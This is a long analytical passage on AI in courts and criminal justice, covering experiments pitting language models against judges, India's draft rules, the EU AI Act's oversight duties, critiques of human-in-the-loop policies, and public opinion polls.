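Sympathy had a large effect on the judges' decisions but no clear effect on those of GPT-4o or the students. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran tried prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a federal judge, without success.

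Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly, but the second row only partly supports this. GPT-4o responded to the precedent, yet it still upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favored the defendant. These decisions were not necessarily errors, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding. But Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may be biased toward affirming, and in a criminal appeals court such a bias would always work against the person convicted.

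The human results are uncertain too. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent favored reversal, which may be due to chance, since there were only 31 judges. Some may also have thought that a defendant's remorse was evidence of his intentions during the war. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it had to work from its own summaries of the trial judgments, which averaged about 164,000 words and were too long for it to process at once.

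### A car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A court had set damages of $750,000 for a severely injured passenger's pain and similar harms. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

The experimenters told some judges to imagine they sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Other judges had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

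GPT-5 received the full materials and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on either, but the judges seemed reluctant to limit the victim's compensation. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases.

The 52% may understate how well the judges followed the law, because the "correct" answer under South Dakota's standard is open to argument, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed Wyoming's firm rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. The Wyoming figure is the fairer comparison, and there the judges still departed from a clear rule in nearly a quarter of cases, while GPT-5 never did.

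Google's Gemini 3 Pro also got every case right, and the only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering. The objection that language models cannot apply a legal rule to settled facts is therefore no longer plausible. Reliability was a more serious problem with earlier models. In a 2025 test that Posner and Saran cite, some models answered as many as half of the questions inconsistently when researchers repeated them exactly.

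Both experiments gave the model agreed or established facts and well-organized arguments from each side. Criminal trials often depend on whether a witness is lying or mistaken, which neither experiment tested, and neither had the model sentence a defendant. The earlier test of a language model on Dane County's bail cases was closer to a criminal court's daily work. In that test the model, an old one, did worse than the judge.

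### What judges use AI for

Judges already use these models, though mostly for tasks other than deciding cases. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* describes a survey sent in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, 112 of whom replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

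| | Judges themselves | Others in their chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% | 39.8% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 16.7% |

Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. If none of the judges who did not respond used AI, the true share of users would be about 14% rather than 60%. Even the lower figure would mean that judges in many federal courts use AI.

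A third of the judges permit or encourage AI in their chambers, about 20% prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. Almost half said their court administration offered no training.

Research can influence a decision even when the judge writes every word of it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. In one case, *Deleon*, the term was "physically restrained", the basis for a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at someone. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use Newsom's opinions to show how the software's design could reduce uncritical reliance on it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that consulting a model makes a judge's interpretation more objective. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the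 seeming neutrality of a model's legal analysis to the hope, going back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging.

Newsom at least disclosed what he had asked. If a judge privately asks a model which side should win and then writes an opinion for that side, the losing party can't challenge the model's answer because they don't know about it.

### What India's draft rules reserve for judges

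In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), which would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The rules were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran (2026).

The draft gives judicial officers exclusive authority over "matters of law, fact and justice". No court may reach a judgment, order or finding of fact through an algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. AI output on a verdict or sentence is "advisory only", and the judge must evaluate the question independently. This requirement is stricter than Virginia's requirement of human "involvement", because a judge who signed an AI-written decision without reading it would clearly violate the draft's rule.

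Other provisions of the draft set a presumption in favor of courts adopting AI responsibly. Courts may use it, with approval and human supervision, for transcription, translation, legal research and summarizing documents.

The draft bans courts from using AI to score anyone's risk for any purpose, including bail and the prediction of reoffending, and no authority may relax this ban. It defines AI so broadly that the ban probably covers simple software like the PSA as well as complex models. A court could therefore seek approval for a language model that suggests a verdict, but probably not for a simple program that scores risk by counting missed court dates.

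If the aim is to avoid mistakes, it is strange to ban risk scores but allow suggested verdicts. Researchers can check a risk score against what released people do, but they cannot check a suggested verdict in this way. The ban makes more sense if it rests on the moral view that courts should not treat people according to statistics about others. But it still allows judges to make the same forecasts themselves.

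The draft also makes the judge solely accountable for a decision made with AI, and the judge cannot blame the software's opacity or false statements. Officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output unless they record a reason for not doing so. A court with a long backlog might record "lack of time" in case after case, unless someone reviews the reasons.

### Volokh's test

India's draft treats human authority as a fixed principle. In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh argues that this authority should depend on results. He says courts should accept a machine whose judgments are as good as those of the people it would replace, regardless of how it works internally. He thinks this would require constitutional changes in the United States.

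His test is a blind competition. A computer program and perhaps ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It does not have to match the best judges, since a court cannot be staffed only with them.

Volokh judges an opinion by whether it persuades the panel, because experts disagree about what makes a legal decision correct. The machine could write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible outcome, then choose the outcome whose opinion it estimates to be the most persuasive. Volokh argues that a panel that accepts the result has concluded that it is right, so it would be odd for the panel to call the machine a bad judge.

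He would introduce such machines gradually. A court would first have the machine draft opinions for a human judge to review. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the machine also passed the competition, the court could let it decide cases by itself, much as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer whose work no longer needs checking.

Automation bias weakens this part of the plan. Judges may leave drafts unchanged because the drafts are good, or because they have stopped reading them closely, and the record would look the same in both cases. The court could occasionally give a judge a draft with a deliberate error to see whether the judge catches it before issuing the judgment.

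The competition has a similar weakness, since a skilled writer can make a bad decision persuasive. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by lawyers. But in court, opposing lawyers point out each other's omissions. In the Kentucky face-match case, a court approved an arrest after reading an account that allegedly left out where the suspect's name came from. Experience does not help much against an omission like that. The panel would need the full case file and the best opinion for the other side.

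As a further check, researchers could give half of the panel an opinion the machine wrote for conviction and the other half one it wrote for acquittal in the same case. If each opinion persuades 90% of its readers, the machine writes well, but its persuasiveness is almost no evidence that it chose the right verdict.

The competition would also need many more than the ten tasks in Volokh's illustration, because a machine that makes a disastrous mistake in 5% of cases has about a 60% chance of completing ten tasks without one.

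For disputed facts, Volokh instead proposes comparing the machine with experienced judges on cases in which the truth is known, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. Both would watch recorded testimony and read documents. This is a better test of a verdict than persuasion, because the verdict can be checked against the truth. Volokh concedes that such cases do not represent all factual disputes.

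Two objections to machine judges carry little weight if a machine passes tests of this kind. The first is that a machine only appears to follow legal rules, because it has no commitment to them and no part in the social life that gives them meaning. But a judge's commitment to the rules does not help a defendant whom that judge wrongly convicts. The second is that a machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Volokh answers that people often do not know their own reasons either. The war-crimes experiment supports this, since sympathy affected the judges' decisions but none of them mentioned it in their explanations.

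### Should judges be liable to be judged?

Some objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect arguments about human accuracy to weaken as technology improves, and they base their case on equality between citizens. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. They would accept machine judges only once there were machine defendants, because a juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant and a machine could not.

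Part of the appeal of this argument is that people who could themselves be put on trial may take more care when judging others. That part fails if a machine already errs less often than people do. The argument also claims that being punished by one's equals differs morally from being punished by a thing. Greater accuracy can't refute that claim, but it can increase the harm done by acting on it. If juries convict three of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine convicts one, insisting on juries means two additional wrongful convictions for every 100 innocent people tried.

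Judges also fit the ideal less well than jurors do. The law applies to a judge as much as to anyone, but a prosperous judge in a quiet suburb is unlikely to face a drug charge after a street search. A judge meets the principle easily if the exposure only has to be formal, but many human judges fail it too if the exposure has to be realistic.

One reply is that citizens would still be judging one another if they voted to adopt the machine, knowing that it might one day try them. This is fairly convincing for narrow rules that require no judgment, such as a fixed formula for calculating a release date. It is less convincing for a verdict, because citizens would have voted on who decides, but none of them would have examined the evidence against this defendant and taken responsibility for condemning him.

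A court could respect both concerns by letting defendants choose. American defendants can already give up a jury in many cases, and an innocent person might well prefer the more accurate judge. But the choice would have to be protected from pressure, because prosecutors could offer a lighter charge to anyone who agreed to a quick trial by machine, much as they do for guilty pleas.

### Accountability and control

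Some purposes of accountability do not require a person to make each decision, although many people conclude that a language model should not hold power because nobody can punish or shame it. A defendant could appeal a machine's decision to a human court. The state could compensate people for wrongful convictions, and an official who approved a defective system could lose their job. A machine could even be easier to investigate than a judge, because researchers can rerun the same case with one fact changed, such as the defendant's race.

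India's draft makes a human judge answerable for the machine's output, which works only if the judge can check that output. A judge with 15 minutes to read a 2,000-page file cannot do so, and would take the blame for a decision that the machine had in effect made.

The strongest objection concerns who controls the model. A government that wants harsher treatment of protesters has to influence many separate judges, some of whom will refuse or complain. If one model decided every case, a single change to its instructions could affect every ruling overnight. An accidental flaw would also affect every case, whereas one judge's bad habits affect only that judge's cases. Volokh regards hacking and the exploitation of unexpected glitches as central practical concerns.

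A good accuracy record describes a model as it was when tested, so it does not rule out harmful changes made later. Courts could reduce this risk by publishing the model's instructions, freezing each version, and retesting it after any change. They could also have several independently built models decide each case and send disagreements to a judge. These measures would protect less well against a government that controlled both the models and the testing than against accidents and outsiders. That is a reason to keep human judges with secure jobs, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

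### Mercy and the power to bend a rule

Mercy means punishing someone less than the law allows, or less than they deserve. Many people doubt that a machine can show it, and the two experiments suggest that models are less likely than judges to depart from the law in anyone's favor.

Some of what looks like mercy is a legal consideration. Courts often count remorse, youth or a dependent child in favor of a lighter sentence, and a model could weigh these facts if instructed to. The war-crimes judges, however, treated a likeable man more leniently than an unlikeable one. They were more willing to overturn his conviction, on a question to which character was supposed to be irrelevant.

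Leniency without a stated reason is also hard to distinguish from favoritism. Judges in Virginia gave young defendants shorter sentences, and Black defendants longer ones, than others with the same score and recommended sentence. A machine that ended both practices would have removed a form of mercy along with possible discrimination.

The judges who avoided the damages cap may have done so because they thought it unjust. Many senior judges share that view, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. Posner and Saran note that such departures from the rule may help the law develop and keep public support. If so, a model that always applies the rule could endanger the rule of law. A criminal court faces the same issue when a mandatory sentence is plainly excessive for the defendant. Whether a model errs less often than judges then depends on whether refusing to apply an unjust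 rule counts as an error.

A model could be built to report that a rule seems unjust, and GPT-4o avoided the damages cap much as the judges did, so language models are not inherently bound to apply the law strictly. But someone would have to decide how often a model should depart from the law, and at present that depends partly on which company's model, and which version, a court happens to use. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judgment and not try to reproduce all of it.

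If forgiveness has value because a member of the community chooses to grant it, a machine cannot supply that value, however well it imitates the result. This argument from mercy justifies letting people reduce a sentence, but not increase one. A court could therefore allow a judge to lower the machine's sentence for any stated reason but never to raise it.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

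If these arguments establish a right to a human decision, defendants could demand a human judge even when a machine would decide their cases more accurately. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, treatment as an individual, and harm to other people. He finds that none of them supports a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court.

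Language models strengthen his case on one point, because they can respond to a defendant who says he has been misunderstood, and a risk score cannot. A model can consider the defendant's argument and give written reasons for accepting or rejecting it. He may get a fuller reply from a model than from a judge who decides bail in under five minutes. Some defendants would still feel that nobody had heard them. That matters, but if a person held the hearing and then followed the machine's advice, they would get little more than the appearance of being heard.

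Huq wrote mainly about tools that predict, and his alternative suits them. A court can check whether a risk score is calibrated, at least for the people it releases. But if a model rates a group of defendants as 90% likely to be guilty, the court cannot check whether 90% of them are, because it has a record only of verdicts. It also has no comparable outcome to check a sentence against.

A defendant facing a verdict therefore could not enforce the right that Huq offers in place of a human judge. Volokh's cases with known answers could supply some of the missing evidence, but only for trials that resemble them. These are likely to be cases that DNA, a recording or someone else's confession eventually settled. When a case depends on one person's word against another's, such evidence may never emerge, and a court could not show the defendant that the machine errs less often than a jury.

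## The EU AI Act and American guidance on human oversight

Police and courts already use AI, so lawmakers have to set rules without evidence that machines reach better verdicts than juries. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses and allows many others if a trained person can overrule the system. The United States has no comparable national law. Some states have their own laws, but agencies otherwise rely on voluntary guidance. One group of advisers would keep AI out of decisions about liberty altogether.

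### Predictions the Act bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as predicting from a man's age, address and job that he will become a burglar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* connects the ban to the principle that the state should judge people by their actual behaviour. Critics of the use of COMPAS in sentencing rely on a similar principle, but the Act applies it mainly to people with no factual link to a crime.

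The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Police who have found a suspect's fingerprints at a burglary could therefore use software to help them assess the case against him.

Predictions about places and goods are also legal. *Recital 42*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the example of customs officers who use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, guidance from the European Commission, likewise excludes maps of where burglaries are likely from the Act's ban. Police may not use profiling alone to rate the risk that a man who has never been a suspect will commit a crime. But they may send more patrols to his street because of a forecast about the neighbourhood,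 which makes them more likely to stop him.

### A reoffending score under the Act

The EU AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI, which broadly means that it infers how to produce its outputs and does not merely follow rules that people wrote. Durham's HART, which predicts whether people the police have arrested will offend again, would count because a computer built its decision trees from past cases. A checklist whose points a committee chose probably would not, even if officers used it for the same purpose.

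The force would then have to check whether the ban applies. The AI Act Service Desk says the ban does not cover a reoffending score for young people in police detention, because verifiable facts already link them to a crime. This is a generous reading, since those facts concern a past crime and the score predicts a future one. Suppose two men have the same age, job and address, and police have arrested only one of them. Police may score only him, although nearly all the data behind the two forecasts would be the same. If the arrest was a mistake, like those that followed false face matches, the facts that made the score legal were wrong too.

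A lawful score is still "high-risk", the Act's term for uses that carry additional duties. Annex III lists these uses, and point 6(d) covers the prediction of reoffending. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work, but it never exempts systems that profile people, including reoffending scores of this kind. The same category covers scores used by probation officers, prisons and criminal courts.

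The Commission has also classified software for judges, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Tool | How the Act treats it, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Profile predicting that someone with no factual link to a crime will offend | Banned |
| Reoffending score for a detained suspect, a defendant or a prisoner | High-risk |
| Rating of a woman's risk of domestic violence, as in VioGén | High-risk |
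| Software that drafts a judgment or suggests how precedents apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Software that checks a judge's finished draft for facts it does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |
| Transcription of hearings, assignment of cases to judges | Not high-risk |

The exemption for checking a finished draft gives courts a reason to have judges decide first and consult the software afterward, when it is less likely to influence the decision.

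These classifications could still change. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and the draft is not binding. The target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires companies to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the police force or court using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

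This is much more demanding than Virginia's requirement that a human decision-maker be involved. But both articles concern what overseers are able to do, so an officer who understands the score and has the authority to reject it, but never does, could satisfy them.

For face searches and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate. Having a second person compare the same photographs is much less useful than checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

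In a court, the obvious overseer is the judge who receives the score. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considered the skills, motivations and biases judges would bring to this role and concluded that it is more than they can handle alone.

A judge sees one case at a time, which makes a faulty score hard to detect. Suppose a score's high-risk flags are meant to be right 60% of the time, but are right only 40% of the time for people from one town. A judge who learns what happened to ten of these people might find that four flags were right. A score that worked as intended would get four or fewer right about one time in six, so the judge has little reason to suspect a fault. The fault would be obvious to an official who could see the results of 500 such cases.

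A judge who ignores a faulty score also protects only one defendant, and may have no authority to stop the court from using the same tool on the next. Banks proposes another way to involve judges in oversight. Judges could decide cases and report apparent errors, while specialists who can see all the results decide whether the court should keep the tool.

### When the duties begin

Police and courts do not have to follow most of these rules yet. The ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2, 2026, according to a review published by the Council of the EU. The duties for high-risk police and court systems were due to begin the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027.

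One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Systems in use before December 2027 must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A police force that started using a reoffending score today and left it unchanged could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied, compared with the four years in total that Durham used HART.

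The exception for unchanged systems also gives police forces a reason not to fix faulty ones. A force that substantially redesigned a faulty score in 2028 would have to meet all the new requirements at once, but it could wait until 2030 if it left the fault in place.

The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. It now requires organisations to "take measures to support" that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter standard for overseers, but only once the high-risk duties begin.

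### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like this assume an ability that people do not have. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on an algorithm, some emphasise officials' freedom to disagree with it, and others require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition. The documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss the evidence usually express doubts, especially about people relying too much on the algorithm.

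Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Second, requiring them to do so anyway makes a bad algorithm seem safe enough to use, and lets the agency using it and the company that sold it blame the official when something goes wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 260 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Legislators approve it because they expect judges to catch half of the mistakes, leaving 130. The judges override the tool 110 times, but they correct only 60 mistakes and reverse 50 decisions that were right, so 250 mistakes remain. That is nearly twice as many as the legislators expected, yet the number of overrides makes the judges look like active supervisors.

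In *Loomis*, the court approved a secret formula partly because it trusted judges, which fits Green's second criticism. India's draft rule, which would make judges solely accountable for decisions made with AI, raises the same concern.

Green also thinks these policies have conflicting aims. Governments adopt algorithms to treat people consistently, and they add human oversight so that decisions can respond to individual circumstances. But each departure from the algorithm to suit one person makes the treatment of similar people less consistent. An oversight law therefore needs to specify which departures justify the loss of consistency, which a general instruction to use discretion doesn't do.

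### The experiments with Chen

Green had run experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited more than 500 people online, who read short profiles of defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction, but their predictions were still less accurate than the algorithm's alone. They also could not tell how accurate the algorithm's predictions were, or their own. Seeing the algorithm's predictions led participants to give higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

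Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, tested decisions as well as predictions. When participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, seeing a risk score made them react more strongly to increases in risk. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. A score can therefore change how much weight people give to risk, even though it is meant only to estimate the risk. An overseer affected in this way would be a poor judge of whether the court was giving risk too much weight.

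The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Real judges in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia often overrode their tools. This does not refute Green, who doubts that people override tools in the right cases. In the example above, 110 overrides would leave 150 mistakes if every override were right and 370 if every one were wrong. In the study of the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm, which supports Green's view.

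Other evidence suggests his conclusion is too broad. Magistrates in Texas responded to errors in the data and to facts that came up at the hearing, and judges in Virginia were lenient toward young people, apparently for reasons other than risk. People seem better suited to correcting the record and applying values the score leaves out than to improving the forecast. An oversight rule could require them to do those two jobs and to leave the forecast alone unless they have a specific reason to doubt it.

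### Making agencies justify a tool first

Green proposes replacing most reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage process. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any planned oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violated basic rights or was untrustworthy, even if a person checked each result. It would then publish its explanation, and could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

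The AI Act has a weaker version of the first stage. Public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Under Article 27, they must describe how people will oversee the system, but they do not have to show that this oversight works. The public does not vote on the assessment and cannot see the part of the EU's database that lists police systems.

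Green's standard would be hard for a small agency to meet. To test whether a score reduces the share of defendants arrested before trial from 20% to 18%, a county would need about 6,000 cases with the score and 6,000 without. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Dane County enrolled roughly 1,900 cases a year in its trial, so a county of that size would need more than six years. Several counties could share a trial, but Green's process would need an exception that let them use the tool while they collected the evidence.

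The process also puts the whole burden of proof on the algorithm. Some of New York's bail judges apparently misjudged risk, but nobody had required the city to prove that unaided judges made good decisions. A fairer process would compare the tool with the agency's current practice and require the agency to publish the error rates of both.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

American guidance leaves more of the decision to each agency. In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a step-by-step framework for choosing and using AI tools. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to police reports, public defenders' work and prisoner classification. The case studies do not approve or reject any technology in general, because the task force reasons that the same technology can raise different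 questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose, on whom, with what data, under which laws and with how much capacity for oversight.

The case study on police reports concerns software that drafts an officer's account of an incident, mainly from the audio of a body camera. The task force's factors reveal several risks in such software:

- **Data.** Audio does not record a silent gesture or an open bottle on a car seat, so the draft may omit them unless the officer adds them.
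- **Purpose.** A judge may rely on the report to find probable cause, and a prosecutor may rely on it to bring charges.
- **Oversight capacity.** The officer who signs the report may be the only person able to correct it, and has probably used the software to save time.

A department could reduce these risks by having officers record what they remember before they see the draft. It could also start with minor incidents that are unlikely to lead to an arrest.

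The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses may not cover a tool that drafts police reports without assessing the reliability of evidence. The AI Act Service Desk does not treat court transcription as high-risk, even though an inaccurate transcript could affect someone's rights, because the software does not interpret the facts or the law. Similar reasoning may apply to the drafting tool. The American framework can cover such a tool because it does not depend on a list of uses, but it is voluntary for police departments, whereas European forces will have to follow the Act.

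Many agencies would also struggle to apply the framework well. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, argues that most lack the expertise to evaluate what companies sell them. His students at Stanford, who worked with the Council's task force, recommend permanent public bodies that could test tools and help agencies choose among them. They compared several models for such a body and thought sentencing commissions came closest to combining expertise, stability and openness.

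The Virginia sentencing commission's score did not reduce imprisonment, which suggests that expertise alone is not enough. A new body would also need the power to make agencies report results and to withdraw its approval when a tool failed.

### Keeping AI to the lowest-risk decisions

A simpler approach is not to use AI for the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. *A Line in the Sand*, a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the Center for Justice Innovation, calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. The moratorium would rule out the reoffending scores that the EU allows.

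Adler and colleagues would still allow AI to help people who are awaiting trial at home. It could summarise their files for a case manager, suggest who needs help most urgently, and match people with housing and other services. They would avoid AI inside jails and prisons if possible, and otherwise limit it to tasks such as speeding up intake or planning for someone's release. Even for these uses, they want agencies to test a system on realistic data first.

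Starting with these decisions also makes mistakes easier to find. If software suggests which clients a case manager should call first, all of the clients are free, so the office can see which of them missed court, whether the software ranked them low or high. By contrast, a bail court cannot learn whether the people it detained would have missed court.

But decisions about helping someone can also affect their liberty. A ranking of who needs urgent help is a kind of risk score. If a case manager has time for 20 of 100 clients and the software leaves out a woman who needs a lift to court, she may miss her hearing and go to jail. A prosecutor who saw the ranking could also use it to argue for detention, so the office would have to keep it out of the court file.

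A moratorium would also leave bail decisions to judges alone, though it is unclear whether it would cover a simple tool like the PSA. Adler and colleagues describe pretrial risk assessments as an earlier technology, but these tools inform the same decision, whether to detain or release someone. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA required cash bail less often, so a moratorium covering the tool would probably have put more people in jail.

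## What the public thinks, and why its views are undeveloped

Virginia and the European Union both require people to stay involved when courts use certain AI tools. In experiments, people rate that arrangement about as fair as a human judge, but pollsters have hardly asked what the person should have to do. They have asked more about police, and most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition. Americans are warier of AI in courts.

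### American polls

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked Americans how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About 2,500 people answered each question.

| Task | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
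| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |

Most people would let AI help identify suspects, but far fewer want it to help choose jurors. The answer "small role" is hard to interpret because it could come from someone who wants police to treat every face match only as a lead, or from someone who wants police to use facial recognition only in murder investigations.

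The National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, asked about courts more directly in November 2025. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that the survey asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between two statements. Some 51% chose the statement that AI will hurt courts, because judges and staff will miss some of its errors and people will find decisions harder to trust. Another 31% chose the statement that AI will help courts work faster and more efficiently, and 18% did not know.

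Voters had seemed much more enthusiastic 11 months earlier. In the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024* (2024), between 63% and 71% said courts should use AI for each of four tasks: answering common questions, translating documents, transcribing hearings and explaining legal jargon.

A voter could, without contradiction, want AI to translate documents and still expect it to do courts more harm than good. The wording also differed. The 2024 question mentioned efficiency and listed only helpful clerical tasks, while the 2025 question contrasted two dangers with speed. People who expected AI to make courts both faster and less reliable therefore had no accurate answer to choose. Opinion may have changed too. The National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2025) links the public's pessimism to news about fake evidence and AI inventing material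 in legal documents.

Losing faith in the courts has apparently not made people eager to automate them. Only 44% of these voters agreed that state courts provide equal justice to all, down from 62% in 2014.

### British polls on facial recognition

In January 2025, researchers surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). When asked whether they "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing", 64% supported it, 11% opposed it and about 25% took neither side. Only 14% supported it strongly.

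Support for facial recognition depended on how and where police would use it, and on how much people trusted the police. Almost everyone (97%) thought it at least sometimes acceptable to compare a picture from a crime scene with police photographs, but only 36% thought it always acceptable. Live cameras scan passers-by for people on a police list, and 81% found them acceptable at airports but 37% in residential streets. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all.

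The Home Office described a crime-scene search only up to the point where the software alerted an officer to a potential match. Someone could approve of that search and still object to a detective having a person arrested without checking the match, as allegedly happened to Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky.

Other British polls give similar results. In February 2026, Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that 64% of 970 adults supported government plans for 40 more vans with live cameras, while 17% opposed them. In Scotland, 72% backed police use of the technology in public spaces to find wanted people, up six points from 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing commissioner survey says*.

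### Experiments with human and machine judges

Polls can't show whether people object to a machine itself or to the way it would treat a defendant. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia separated the two in an experiment with 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Depending on the version, participants read that a person or an algorithm had rejected a man's claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, denied him bail on a drug charge, or given him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent.

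The procedure also varied. In some versions John had a hearing, and when the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In some versions the reasoning worked like a flowchart, so anyone could follow it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The table shows the sum of these effects for each procedure, relative to a human procedure with neither.

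| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, reasoning hard to follow | 0 | −0.47 |
| Hearing only | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Understandable reasoning only | +0.31 | −0.16 |
| Both | +0.60 | +0.14 |

An algorithm that offers both scores about the same as a human who offers neither, and the difference of 0.14 could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that people sometimes see a robot court as no less fair than a human one.

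The table assumes that a hearing helps a human and an algorithm equally. If so, hearings and explanations let an algorithm with a good procedure catch up with a human who has a poor one, but they do not narrow the gap when both follow the same procedure. Comparing a good algorithmic procedure with a poor human one is realistic, because bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

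The gap was also small compared with the disagreement among participants. The study's margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. If one person rated a human and another rated an algorithm, the human would get the higher rating only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

The gap was not clearly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund. Participants may have reacted to the word "algorithm" without considering which decisions suit an algorithm. But the estimate was too rough to rule out a gap twice as large for the sentence as for the refund.

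### Adding a human reviewer

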